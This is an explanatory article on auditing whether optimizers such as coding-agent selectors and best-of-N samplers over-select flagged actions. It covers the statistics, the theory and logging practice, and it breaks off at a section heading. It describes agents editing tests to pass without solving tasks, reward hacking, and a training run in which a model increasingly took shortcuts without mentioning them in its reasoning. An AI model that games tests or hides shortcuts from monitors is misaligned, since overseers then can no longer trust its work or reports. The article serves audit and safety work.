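# Auditing whether deployed optimizers over-select flagged action categories relative to their base rate

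## What a selection-ratio audit compares

A selection-ratio audit checks software that scores several possible actions and takes the highest-scoring one. The auditor marks one kind of action as suspect, then measures its share of the actions the software chose and its share of the options that were available. The selection ratio is the first share divided by the second. A ratio above 1 means the software takes suspect actions more often than a random pick from the same options would.

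Coding agents are a simple example. A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task by issuing commands to a computer and reading the output over repeated turns. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran such agents with an extra step at every turn. One model, the generator, drafted four or eight possible next commands. Another model, the selector, read the task, the history and the drafts, and picked one command to run. A few of the drafts might edit the tests that decide whether the task counts as solved, which can be honest work or a way to pass without solving anything. A selection-ratio audit compares how often the selector picks those drafts with how often the generator proposes them.

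Bhandari and colleagues name test edits as a shortcut that a selector might favour, because the selector judges candidates by apparent progress. Their turn-by-turn figures cover eight kinds of behaviour, such as editing a file or installing a package, but none separates test edits from other edits. The figures therefore can't show whether a selector over-selects test edits relative to their base rate.

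### The terms

The generator and selector together form an *optimizer*, a system that scores several possible actions and takes the highest-scoring one, or favours those with high scores. Each draft is a *candidate*, whether or not the selector took it. The *objective* is the score that the optimizer actually maximizes, which may differ from what its owners or the public want. For these coding agents, nobody wrote the objective down as a formula. The selector was instructed to choose the candidate "most likely to make correct, genuine progress", but the objective is whatever the selector favours in practice, which may be something else.

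Other systems have an explicit score. In *best-of-N*, a program draws N candidates from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. The score often comes from a *reward model*, a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer. Because these predictions are imperfect, the top-scoring output can be bad. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) and much other work call this reward hacking.

*Objective misspecification* is a systematic difference between the objective and what people want from the system. The standard example is an objective that omits a cost. In *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019) imagine software that sets insurance prices by maximizing its estimate of the return. Some pricing strategies exploit customers' psychology or their reluctance to shop around, and these carry an expected cost in later fines, compensation or boycotts. The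 software's estimate omits that cost, so it overstates the return on exploitative strategies.

An error in the objective changes which action is chosen only if it favours some candidates over others. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that adding one constant to every score makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged. A selection ratio can therefore detect only errors that correlate with the action category the auditor has flagged.

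The *flagged category* is a class of actions that the auditor has marked as suspect, using a stated rule, before looking at what the optimizer chose. The rule comes first because an auditor who has already seen the choices could adjust it to make the ratio look alarming or fine.

### The arithmetic

The *base rate* is the share of candidates that fall in the flagged category, averaged over decisions. It equals the flagged share expected if each pick were drawn at random from its own list of candidates. Bhandari and colleagues compared the flagged share of actual picks with this rate to separate the selector's preferences from the generator's tendencies.

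Take 10,000 turns with eight candidates each. Of the 80,000 drafts, 1,600 edit the tests, so the base rate is 2%. Of the 10,000 commands that ran, 300 edit the tests, a chosen share of 3%. (The numbers are invented.) The *selection ratio* is the flagged share of chosen actions divided by the base rate:

selection ratio = 0.03 / 0.02 = 1.5

The *selection odds ratio* uses odds in place of shares. It is the odds that a chosen action is flagged divided by the odds that a candidate is:

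selection odds ratio = (0.03 / 0.97) / (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 1.52

Beale and colleagues call this odds ratio the unethical odds ratio and write it as the Greek letter Upsilon. The selection ratio and the odds ratio are nearly equal when flagged actions are rare, but differ more when they are common. For example, with a base rate of 40% and a chosen share of 60%, the selection ratio is 1.5 and the odds ratio is 2.25. The selection ratio also has a ceiling, because the chosen share cannot exceed 100%. At a base rate of 40%, it cannot exceed 2.5, however strong the preference, while the odds ratio has no upper limit.

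A more familiar way to read the odds ratio is as a ratio of selection rates. In the example, the selector took 300 of 1,600 flagged drafts, or 18.75%, and 9,700 of 78,400 unflagged drafts, or about 12.4%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.52 again, and the match is exact when every decision has the same number of candidates. American employment law uses a similar comparison. The four-fifths rule, which Raghavan and Kim (2026) examine in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, compares the rates at which a hiring tool selects applicants from different demographic groups, and treats a rate below four-fifths of the most favoured group's as a warning sign.

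Ecologists have long used "selection ratio" to mean the share of an animal's time or sightings in a habitat, divided by the share of the landscape that habitat covers. *A reformulation of the selection ratio shed light on resource selection functions* recommends reporting the difference between the two shares alongside the ratio, which is also good advice for optimizer audits. A ratio of 1.5 means 100 extra test edits in 10,000 turns if the base rate is 2%, but 2,000 if it is 40%.

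If the generator drafts each candidate independently, about 15% of the eight-draft lists contain at least one test edit. A selector that chose a test edit whenever one was available would therefore have a chosen share of about 15% and a ratio of about 7.5. The observed ratio of 1.5 means that the selector chooses test edits more often than their base rate, but far less often than it could.

### What counts as editing a test

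All these figures depend on how the flag is defined. Flagging every command that changes a test file is a poor rule, because it would mostly flag useful work. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 6,728 successful patches by agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python programming tasks, and found that 81.5% of the patches edit a test file. When they planted small bugs in the patched code, the tests that agents had added caught 68% of them.

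A narrower rule gives a much lower base rate. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of 1,259 agent-written fixes for slow code, 37% of the fixes change at least one test file, but only three (about 0.2%) remove a test. Both studies count finished patches, whereas an audit would count candidate commands, so neither figure can serve as a base rate for the agent above. A sensible flag would probably be narrower than "changes a test file" but broader than "removes a test", for instance "deletes an existing test, or changes its expected result to match what the code now produces". Someone would also need to read the edits to apply this flag, since file names don't show what changed.

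### Proposal faults and selection faults

A selection-ratio audit counts rejected drafts as well as the actions the agent took because the share of bad actions among those taken is the base rate multiplied by the selection ratio. Counting only the bad actions taken would be simpler, but it wouldn't separate these two factors.

Suppose 3% of an agent's executed commands improperly edit the tests. If the generator also proposes such edits 3% of the time, the selection ratio is 1, and the selector neither over-selects nor under-selects them. If the generator proposes them only 0.5% of the time, the ratio is 6, and the selector is over-selecting them. If the generator proposes them 12% of the time, the ratio is 0.25, and the selector is acting as a safeguard by filtering most of them out. The raw count of executed edits is the same in all three cases.

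An optimizer can select too many flagged candidates because its generator proposes too many (a *proposal fault*) or because its objective ranks them too high (a *selection fault*). The developer can fix a proposal fault by retraining the generator, changing its instructions or filtering its drafts. In that case, replacing one indifferent selector with another would leave the agent editing tests 3% of the time. To fix a selection fault, the developer has to change the score, by adding the missing penalty or using a different selector. Retraining the generator to propose half as many flagged candidates would roughly halve the number selected, but the selector would still favor them, and the number would rise again if a later generator proposed more.

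Blocking the action, for example by making the test files read-only, works against either fault. But it requires a list of forbidden actions, and EPFL's *Ethics and AI*, a summary of the work by Beale and co-authors, notes that specifying unethical strategies in advance may be impossible. A selector that rewards apparent progress may also favour other shortcuts once the tests are locked, such as copying a published solution.

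In a long task, the two faults can reinforce each other, because each command that runs changes what the generator sees next. If the selector picks a dubious test edit at turn 5, the generator may propose more of the same at turn 6, and some of the apparently high base rate is then a result of the earlier selection. For the same reason, the base rate has to come from the lists that the selector actually faced. An agent running without a selector encounters different situations, so its behavior there doesn't show what this selector had to choose from.

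### Systems with a candidate list and systems without one

The audit needs a record of the losing candidates, which agents with a selector can easily produce. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the program that calls the model draws several candidate actions, has a verifier choose one and passes only the winner to the rest of the agent. That program has the full list when the verifier chooses and could save it. In December 2025 Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, introduced a similar selector, a judge that evaluates the solutions of several agents working in parallel and recommends one. Each candidate is an entire solution, and the user may overrule the recommendation, so an auditor would have to decide whether "chosen" means what the judge recommended or what the user kept.

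Social media feeds choose among candidates on a much larger scale. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), the For You feed on X gathers posts from accounts a user follows and from elsewhere, then applies ten filters. A model predicts the likelihood of fifteen user reactions to each remaining post, from liking it to reporting it, and a weighted sum of these predictions, with some adjustments, determines which posts appear. The auditor must specify whether the base rate is measured before or after filtering. If a filter removes half of all flagged posts before scoring, the feed as a whole might look neutral relative to the unfiltered list even though the scoring model strongly favours the flagged posts that remain. A test of the objective should therefore use the list that the scoring model received.

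An ad auction could supply a similar log, with the competing ads as candidates and the winning ad as the choice. Outsiders would struggle to build this log for X, because PPC Land found no documentation of ad ranking in the released code and no values for the weights in the feed's score. A pricing tool that tries a fixed menu of strategies can save that menu as its list of candidates, but a tool that searches a continuous range of prices never produces such a list. For such tools, Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators sample the space of strategies themselves, which would make the base rate depend partly on how they sample.

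Many language models have no selector when people use them. Training has already shifted the model toward outputs that scored well, and it produces a single answer. According to Wahi, selection leaves a pool of candidates and a set of decisions to inspect, while a trained model's parameters are available but hard to interpret. Candidates did exist during training, however. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes judges that examined groups of attempts at the same task and looked for passing solutions that exploited gaps in the tests. A developer who kept records of such attempts could check whether the training reward favoured flagged ones. This check would describe only the training reward, and the deployed model might still behave differently.

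Without a list of the options an optimizer considered, auditors need a substitute for the base rate. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, put shopping questions to three AI search engines and compared popular brands with the average brand in a sample of 1,176. The most popular fifth received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many citations as the average. This resembles a selection ratio, but nobody knows which brands the engines considered before answering, so auditors can't use it to tell a proposal fault from a selection fault. The sample also included only brands that at least one engine had mentioned five or more times, which left out the brands that all three ignored. Including them would have lowered the average and probably raised the multiples.

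### Where the idea comes from

Over-selection can arise when a system picks the best of many uncertain scores. A category with slightly higher or more variable scores can be picked far more often than its share of the options. This effect is the basis for Beale and co-authors' principle that an optimizer will disproportionately pick unethical strategies unless its objective allows for the risk.

The other source is the economics of discrimination, where economists have long studied whether lenders and employers treat one group of people worse than another. They compare decision rates between groups, send out pairs of applications that differ in one attribute, and use outcome tests, which look at how the selected cases turned out. The "flag" in this work marks a group of people rather than a kind of action, but the problem is much the same. Software now makes some of these decisions too. Stanford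 HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* reports that secret internal algorithms at the US tax authority drive a racial disparity in whose returns it audits.

No standard audit of AI systems appears to be called a "selection ratio" audit, so an auditor has to assemble one from these parts. The economists' experience gives more reason for caution. A bank that approves fewer loans for one group may be discriminating, or it may be applying one standard to applicants whose finances differ. Similarly, a selector's ratio of 1.5 for test edits could be justified if the tests needed changing on the turns where the generator proposed those edits.

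## Theory: how strongly picking the best action favours a category

An optimizer that picks the top-scoring candidate can favour a category whose scores are slightly higher or more variable, and how much it does so depends heavily on how many candidates it compares. With the same objective and generator, the selection ratio can be 1.3 for a list of two and 4.5 for a list of a thousand.

### The unethical optimization principle

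Beale and colleagues consider an optimizer that searches many strategies for the one with the highest apparent return. Robert MacKay, a mathematician and co-author, summarized the result in Axios' *Rooting out AI bias* (2020), saying that "if there is an advantage to something that will be perceived as unethical", machine learning will quite likely find it.

The formal model relates the true return T on a strategy s to three other quantities:

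T(s) = A(s) − C(s) + Q(s)

A is the apparent return, which the optimizer maximizes. C is the cost of later penalties, which the optimizer ignores. Q covers every other forecasting error. Strategies with a positive C are "Red" and the rest are "Green". In an audit, strategies are candidates, A is the objective, Red is the flagged category, and the proportion of Red strategies, η, is the base rate.

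A strategy here can be a whole pricing rule that turns customers' details into quotes, and such a rule is Red if it uses names in a discriminatory way. Beale and colleagues cite a 2018 newspaper report that several British motor insurers quoted appreciably more for a fictitious "Mohammed Smith" than for a "John Smith" with identical details. The ignored cost can be very large. Banks have paid over $276 billion in penalties for misconduct, although that misconduct came too early to involve AI.

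Rearranging the equation gives A = (T − Q) + C. Suppose that T − Q has the same distribution among Red strategies as among Green ones. Red strategies then look better on average, by the average size of the ignored cost. If the cost varies from one Red strategy to another, their apparent returns will usually be more spread out too. Two numbers describe the advantage:

- Δ is the Red average minus the Green average.
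- 1 + γ is the Red standard deviation divided by the Green one.

The model outputs the selection odds ratio, Upsilon. An odds ratio of 10 raises the chance of a Red choice from 5% to about 35%, or from 1% to about 9%.

### The limits for very large searches

Suppose the optimizer draws strategies independently and the best one has apparent return x. All the others scored below x, whether the winner is Red or Green. The odds that the winner is Red therefore depend only on how common the two kinds are at exactly x:

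odds that the winner is Red = [η / (1 − η)] × [density of Red returns at x / density of Green returns at x]

The first bracket is the odds for a random pick, so the second is the odds ratio for a winner at x. As the search grows, the winning return moves further into the upper tail, so the limit depends on what happens to the density ratio there. Beale and colleagues reach the same limits by a longer argument that uses extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest value in a sample.

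**Gaussian returns.** Let Green returns have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If Red returns have the same spread and a mean higher by Δ, the density ratio at x is exp(Δx − Δ²/2). This grows without limit as x rises, however small Δ is. If the means are equal and Red returns are more spread out, the ratio is

exp{(x²/2) × [1 − 1/(1 + γ)²]} / (1 + γ)

which eventually grows faster still, because x appears squared. Any advantage at all sends the odds ratio to infinity, and the chance of a Red choice approaches 100% whatever the base rate.

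**Exponential returns** have a thicker upper tail, with density proportional to exp(−x). A shift of Δ multiplies the density at every high x by the same factor, exp(Δ), so the odds ratio levels off, at about 1.65 for Δ = 0.5. If Red has a wider spread, the odds ratio still grows without bound.

**Pareto returns.** Here the share of Green strategies above x is x^(−ν), where a smaller ν means a fatter tail, with more extreme values. The density ratio is

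(1 + γ)^ν × [x / (x − Δ)]^(ν+1)

As x grows, the second factor tends to 1, because a fixed bonus of Δ is negligible beside a very large return. The odds ratio therefore tends to (1 + γ)^ν. For ν = 7 this is about 1.4 if Red returns are 5% more spread out, and about 17 if they are 50% more spread out. With a base rate of 1%, the chance of choosing Red in these two cases is about 1.4% and 15%. Student's t distribution, a common fat-tailed alternative to the Gaussian, has the same limit.

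Fat tails limit over-selection because both kinds of strategy produce extreme values, in nearly fixed proportions. This holds only if the two tails are equally fat. Beale and colleagues show that if the Red tail is fatter, Red strategies win with a probability approaching 1. The same happens when returns have an upper bound and the Red bound is higher.

The limits can be poor approximations for searches of ordinary size. Beale and colleagues simulated searches over 10,000 strategies, 10% of them Red, and repeated each setting 10,000 times. The table compares their results with the formulas' limits.

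| Distribution of returns | Red advantage | Red share of winners | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Shifted up by 0.5 | 41.4% | 100% |
| Gaussian | Spread 1.2 times as wide | 54.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian | Both | 86.8% | 100% |
| Student's t, ν = 12 | Shifted up by 0.5 | 20.4% | 10% |
| Student's t, ν = 12 | Spread 1.2 times as wide | 33.7% | 49.8% |
| Student's t, ν = 12 | Both | 50.1% | 49.8% |

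With Gaussian returns and a shift alone, the chance of selecting a Red strategy approaches 1 as the search grows, yet Green strategies still won most of the searches. Over-selection disappears in the limit if the returns instead follow Student's t, but Red strategies won at twice their base rate. An auditor who knows the size of the search should therefore calculate the ratio for that size rather than rely on the limit. Beale and colleagues supply a few lines of code that do this by averaging the chance that the best Red return beats every Green one.

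### How far the assumptions hold

Red strategies look better to the optimizer because the model assumes that T − Q, roughly the true return after penalties, has the same distribution for Red and Green. If Red strategies are just as good after the penalty, they must look better before it. An ignored cost alone doesn't guarantee this advantage.

Suppose instead that Red strategies have the same distribution of apparent returns as the others, and penalties only make them worse than they look. The objective still omits the penalties, but Δ and γ are both zero, so the optimizer picks Red strategies at their base rate. The selection ratio can therefore be 1 even when the objective omits a serious cost.

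Which assumption is more realistic depends on the application. Beale and colleagues remark that someone could presumably tweak any ethical strategy to make it more profitable but unethical. That is plausible for insurance pricing, where exploiting customers tends to raise revenue. It is much less obvious that a coding agent's selector will score test edits above other commands, so an audit would have to check whether it does.

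The claim about spread needs a condition as well. The variance of Red apparent returns is

Var(T − Q) + Var(C) + 2 Cov(T − Q, C)

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The 2019 version of the paper inferred a wider Red spread from the variation in costs alone. The published version adds a condition on the correlation, and rightly so. If the standard deviation of the cost is half that of T − Q, any correlation below −0.25 makes the Red spread narrower than the Green one. A negative correlation is easy to imagine, since a heavy penalty lowers the true return. With Gaussian returns, a very large search would then select Red strategies less often than their base rate, even if their average apparent return were higher.

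The basic model also treats returns as independent, although similar strategies usually earn similar returns. A search over near-copies therefore has fewer independent chances of a high score than the number of strategies suggests. Beale and colleagues joined 1,001 independent Gaussian values with straight lines and sampled the resulting curve at about 10,000 points. High values became roughly independent once the points were one or two units apart, so the 10,000 points amounted to perhaps 500 to 1,000 independent draws. The equivalent number is harder to estimate for real strategy spaces, because the dependence may differ between regions.

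Finally, η is meaningful only if there is some way to measure the strategy space. For example, a tool might add a surcharge of between 1% and 100%, with everything above 50% flagged. About half of the surcharges are flagged if the auditor samples them evenly, but only about 15% are if the auditor samples evenly on a logarithmic scale. The choice of scale therefore changes the base rate, and hence the ratio, by a factor of more than three. Best-of-N sampling from a language model avoids this problem because the model's output probabilities determine how often each kind of candidate appears.

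### The best-of-N identity

An exact formula gives how strongly picking the best action from a list of any fixed length favours a category, however the scores are distributed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives it to study why language models agree more with users' false beliefs after training on human preferences, but it applies to any flagged category.

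Let g be 1 for a flagged candidate and 0 for any other. Let U be a candidate's score percentile, the fraction of the generator's outputs that score no higher. A particular candidate wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability U^(N−1). Any of the N candidates could be the winner, so the chance that a flagged one wins is N times the average of g × U^(N−1). Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average of U^(N−1) is 1/N. Subtracting the base rate then leaves a covariance:

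chosen share − base rate = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

The optimizer over-selects flagged candidates exactly when being flagged goes along with a high value of U^(N−1). Dividing the chosen share by the base rate gives a more convenient form:

selection ratio = the average of N × U^(N−1) over flagged candidates

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) uses the same weight, N × U^(N−1), to describe how best-of-N changes the distribution of a model's outputs. With eight candidates, the weight is 0.06 at the median, 3.8 at the 90th percentile and 7.5 at the 99th. With 64 candidates, it falls to 0.08 at the 90th percentile and rises to 34 at the 99th. If every flagged candidate were near the 90th percentile, an audit would find strong over-selection at N = 8 and almost none at N = 64, even with the same objective.

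The identity assumes that no two candidates tie for the top score. Ties are common when the score is pass/fail or a grade from 1 to 10. If the optimizer breaks ties at random, the identity still holds as long as the auditor also ranks tied candidates at random before calculating percentiles.

Selectors that read all the drafts together, as in the coding agents that Bhandari and colleagues tested, pose a harder problem. How such a selector rates one draft may depend on the others, so the draft has no fixed percentile. An auditor can still measure the selection ratio, but can't use the identity to predict the ratio for another N.

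### Half a standard deviation, step by step

Suppose flagged candidates are rare and score half a standard deviation higher than the others, with both groups Gaussian and equally spread out. Write d = 0.5 for the advantage and M for the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Substituting the Gaussian curves into the identity gives

selection ratio = E[exp(dM − d²/2)]

where E means the average over many lists. This is the Gaussian density ratio from the large-search limit, averaged over the winning scores that lists of this length produce. It comes to about 1.3 for two candidates, 1.9 for eight and 2.9 for 64. At 10,000 candidates it is about 6, close to the odds ratio of 6.4 implied by the 41.4% in Beale and colleagues' simulation.

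The formula can also be used to estimate a category's advantage from its selection ratio. The earlier coding agent wrote eight drafts per turn and had a selection ratio of 1.5 for test edits. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, that ratio corresponds to an advantage of about 0.3 standard deviations. The same advantage would give a ratio of about 1.2 with two drafts and about 2.0 with 64. An auditor comparing an agent that drafts two commands with one that drafts 64 could easily blame the selector for a difference caused by the number of drafts.

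Near-duplicate drafts weaken the effect of selection. If the eight drafts are four pairs of duplicates, the selector is choosing among only four distinct drafts, and an advantage of half a standard deviation gives a ratio of 1.6 instead of 1.9. Language models often repeat themselves, so the nominal N can overstate the number of distinct drafts.

### The ceiling on the ratio

An optimizer can choose a flagged candidate only when the list contains one, however strongly it favours them. Wahi similarly notes that whether best-of-N finds a rare exploit depends on how often the base model produces it and on the number of draws.

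If each candidate is flagged independently with probability q, all N are unflagged with probability (1 − q)^N. The chosen share therefore can't exceed 1 − (1 − q)^N, and the selection ratio can't exceed

[1 − (1 − q)^N] / q

With q = 0.02, the ceiling is about 2 for two candidates, 7.5 for eight (the figure given earlier) and 36 for 64. It never exceeds N or 1/q. For very rare actions, N is the tighter limit. For example, when N is 8, an action that makes up one in 10,000 candidates can make up at most about eight in 10,000 choices. For common actions in long lists, 1/q is the tighter limit.

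The ratio's ceiling is lower if flagged candidates cluster in the same lists. In the extreme case, 2% of the lists contain only test edits and the other 98% contain none. The base rate is still 2%, but the optimizer never has to choose between a test edit and another action, so the ratio must be 1. Only a *mixed set*, a list with both flagged and unflagged candidates, can reveal a preference. A ratio near 1 is therefore weak evidence of neutrality if few of the lists were mixed.

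### Training in place of selection

When a deployed model has no selector, the optimization happened during training. A standard method trains the model to get a high reward r, with a penalty for moving away from the base model it started as. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A number β sets the strength of the optimization, and a larger β means a smaller penalty.

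The ideal result of this training multiplies the base model's probability of each output by exp(βr), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Shapira and colleagues show that the flagged share changes by

Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(βr) under the base model. This has the same structure as the best-of-N identity, with exp(βr) in place of the power of the percentile. It also follows that the selection odds ratio is simply the average of exp(βr) over flagged outputs divided by its average over unflagged ones. If both groups have Gaussian rewards with the same spread, and the flagged mean is higher by d, the odds ratio is exp(βd).

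Training and best-of-N selection can be roughly compared by their KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-N, Wahi gives an upper bound of log N − (N − 1)/N, a result due to Beirami and co-authors, which is about 1.2 for eight candidates. If rewards are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, training reaches the same divergence at a β of about 1.55. A rare category with an advantage of half a standard deviation then has a ratio of about 2.2 under training and 1.9 under best-of-eight. At the bound for 64 candidates, the ratios are about 3.5 and 2.9. The two methods therefore amplify a small advantage by similar amounts when their KL divergence is equal. However, best-of-N can multiply a category's rate by at most N, while training has no such limit, and enough of it can make a very rare behaviour common.

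When β is small, only mean rewards matter, so the flagged share rises if flagged outputs have the higher mean. Strong optimization can reverse this. In a construction by Shapira and colleagues, every flagged output has a reward of 1, while unflagged outputs usually have a reward of 0 but occasionally a much higher one. If the high reward is 3 and occurs with probability 10%, the unflagged mean is only 0.3, and at β = 0.5 the odds ratio is about 1.2 in favour of flagged outputs. At β = 2 it falls to about 0.18 because the rare high-reward outputs dominate.

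These formulas describe ideal training. Real algorithms only approximate it because computing power is limited and the model can't represent every distribution, so the formulas are a better guide to the direction of a shift than to its exact size.

### When a lower-scoring category wins

The same kind of reversal happens with best-of-N. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study when a reward model chooses wrong answers to problems with checkable solutions. This happens whenever the best-scoring wrong answer scores higher than the best-scoring correct one. They call this tail competition because, when many answers are sampled, both scores come from the upper tails of their distributions.

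With two candidates, the category that usually wins a head-to-head comparison is over-selected. If scores are Gaussian, that is the category with the higher mean. With very many candidates, the category with the wider spread wins, whatever the means. A category with a lower mean and a wider spread is therefore under-selected in short lists and over-selected in long ones, and the reverse is true of a category with a higher mean and a narrower spread.

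Yano and colleagues found that wrong answers often have the lower mean score and larger variance. They scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. On all three combinations of dataset and model for which they report score statistics, five of the six reward models gave wrong answers a lower mean but a larger variance. About 71% of cases showed this pattern when measured problem by problem.

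A larger variance doesn't necessarily mean that the upper tail is fatter, though. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the wrong answers' scores had a longer lower tail than upper tail for every reward model. Some of the extra variance therefore came from answers with very low scores, which are never picked.

The effect on choices was still large for some problems. With one of the smaller reward models, overall accuracy rose from 32.6% at N = 32 to 37.3% at N = 8,192, but accuracy on the subset of problems where the researchers identified reward hacking fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. This shows that average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some problems falls sharply, but not how common the problem is, because the researchers chose the subset for its reward hacking.

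To illustrate the reversal, suppose unflagged scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while flagged scores have mean −1 and standard deviation 1.4. The table compares this category with the earlier one, which scores half a standard deviation higher. Flagged candidates are rare in both cases.

| Candidates (N) | Ratio if the mean is 0.5 higher and the spread is the same | Ratio if the mean is 1 lower and the spread is 1.4 times as wide |
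|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| 64 | 2.9 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 1.6 |

The optimizer appears to be a good filter against the second category at N = 8, where it chooses that category half as often as a random pick would, but at N = 1,000 it chooses it 60% more often than random.

Yano and colleagues give a formula for roughly where the balance turns:

N* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

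Here that is exp[1 / (2 × 0.16)], or about 23. The actual ratio at N = 23 is only 0.58, and it doesn't reach 1 until N is about 215.

The gap arises because the formula approximates the highest of N standard normal draws by √(2 log N), which is too high for short lists. At N = 23 the approximation gives 2.5, where the two upper tails cross, so a flagged candidate is more likely than an unflagged one to exceed any score above that. But the best of 23 unflagged candidates averages only about 1.9, and a single unflagged candidate exceeds 2.5 about once in 160 draws. Yano and colleagues describe N* as a leading-order scale, and an auditor shouldn't treat it as a safe limit.

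A category can be over-selected without winning most of the time. Yano and colleagues mention a version of the formula that accounts for the share of each kind of candidate. Under that version, flagged candidates with a base rate of 2% win about half the lists when each list has roughly a million candidates, but over-selection begins with lists thousands of times shorter.

A wide spread in scores can come from noise in the scoring as well as from real differences in quality. Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-N to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. If a reward model scores one category less reliably than another, it will overestimate more actions in that category. Picking the top-scoring action from a long list will then favour that category, even if the reward model has no average bias towards it.

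### Why an audit must report N

A selection ratio is hard to interpret without the number of candidates, N. A ratio of 1.9 results from a modest advantage at N = 8, but is almost the highest possible value at N = 2. A low ratio in short lists doesn't show that the ratio will be low in longer ones, because short lists rarely contain the very high scores that win in long lists.

A synthetic experiment by Khalaf and colleagues shows how much can be missed by testing with a short list of candidates. They took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy score match the true reward everywhere except at the very top, where a higher score meant a worse response. With the top 5% corrupted, about 10% of winners come from the corrupted region when there are N = 2 candidates, and about 92% do when N = 50. From around N = 50, a gentler selection rule achieved a true reward about 10% higher than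 plain best-of-N.

Their gentler rule, soft best-of-N, draws the winner at random with odds that favour high scores. A temperature setting controls how strongly, from giving every candidate an equal chance to always picking the top score. In such systems the temperature, like N, affects the selection ratio, so an audit should report both.

An auditor who has scored lists of 64 candidates can also estimate the ratio for lists of eight, by drawing random subsets of eight and finding the top-scoring candidate in each. Estimating the ratio for 64 from lists of eight requires guesswork about the upper tail of the scores, because eight candidates seldom include one good enough to win among 64. A developer who raises N from 8 to 64 therefore needs a new audit, even if the generator and the score stay the same.

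## Estimating the ratio from decision logs

An auditor estimates a selection ratio from a log in five steps, taken in this order:

1. Write down the flag rule.
2. Log every candidate for each decision, with a mark on the one the optimizer chose.
3. Hide the marks and label each candidate as flagged or unflagged.
4. Compare the choices with a uniform draw, which gives every candidate on the same list an equal chance.
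5. Report the uncertainty along with the ratio.

The arithmetic is easy. Most wrong answers come from the log and the labels.

### The flag rule and the log

The auditor can settle the flag rule on practice data. Two people apply a draft rule to a few hundred candidates from decisions outside the audit, discuss their disagreements, and rewrite the rule until they mostly agree. The rule then stays fixed, even if it seems to misclassify some cases in the audited log. The auditor can report those cases separately.

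Each log entry needs the full candidate list in the order presented, any scores, the chosen candidate and the optimizer's full input at the time of the choice. The order matters because a language model that reads drafts as a numbered list may favour certain positions. If test edits tended to come first and the selector favoured the first draft, the ratio would exceed 1 for a reason unrelated to tests. Shuffling the drafts before the selector reads them removes this problem.

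Duplicates should stay in the log as separate entries, since a uniform draw picks among entries. If the owner can store only some decisions, they should choose which ones at random. A log of only failed tasks, for example, would miss the test edits that made a task pass.

### Labelling errors

Labellers tend to examine a command more closely when they know the agent ran it than when they know the agent rejected it. Suppose they catch 90% of the improper test edits among executed commands, but only 60% among rejected drafts. With eight drafts per turn, a neutral selector would then appear to have a ratio of about 1.4. Executed commands also leave traces that rejected drafts lack, such as output reporting that all tests pass. A labeller should therefore see only the candidate and what came before it. Using a program to apply the same pattern to every draft, as Bhandari and colleagues did, avoids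 this bias.

Automatic labels have errors of their own, and for a rare flag the false alarms do more harm than the misses. Suppose flagged actions make up 1% of candidates and 3% of choices, so the true ratio is 3. A classifier catches 90% of flagged actions (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It reports:

- candidates: 0.9 × 1% + 0.01 × 99% = 1.89%
- choices: 0.9 × 3% + 0.01 × 97% = 3.67%

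The measured ratio is only 1.9. More than half of the candidates that the classifier flags are false alarms, and these are about as common among choices as among candidates, so they pull the ratio towards 1. The misses do not change the ratio here, since without false alarms the shares would be 0.9% and 2.7%, and the ratio would still be 3.

An auditor who knows the false-alarm rate can subtract it from both shares before dividing, which gives 2.67 / 0.89 = 3. But when the flag is rare, a small error in that rate can change the result a lot. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would give a corrected ratio of 2.3, and assuming 1.5% would give 5.6. It's safer to have people read everything the classifier flagged, still without knowing what the optimizer chose, and remove the false alarms. In this example they would read less than 2% of the candidates.

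Misses cancel only if the classifier misses the same proportion of chosen and rejected candidates. A flag that relies on a model's stated reasoning can easily break this condition. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which a small training run, not part of any production model, put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant.

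A keyword flag would have shown a large improvement in that run, while a flag based on the solutions would have shown a deterioration. By the end, even a flag that caught every admitted shortcut would have missed over a third of all shortcuts.

The same thing can happen within a single turn if the selector reads each draft's reasoning and avoids drafts whose reasoning states a shortcut. Suppose the selector chooses from eight drafts per turn and its true ratio for shortcuts is 2. If the reasoning states 90% of the rejected shortcuts but only 40% of the chosen ones, an audit based on stated reasoning gives a ratio of about 1.0. The flag should therefore depend on what the command does.

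### The uniform-draw test

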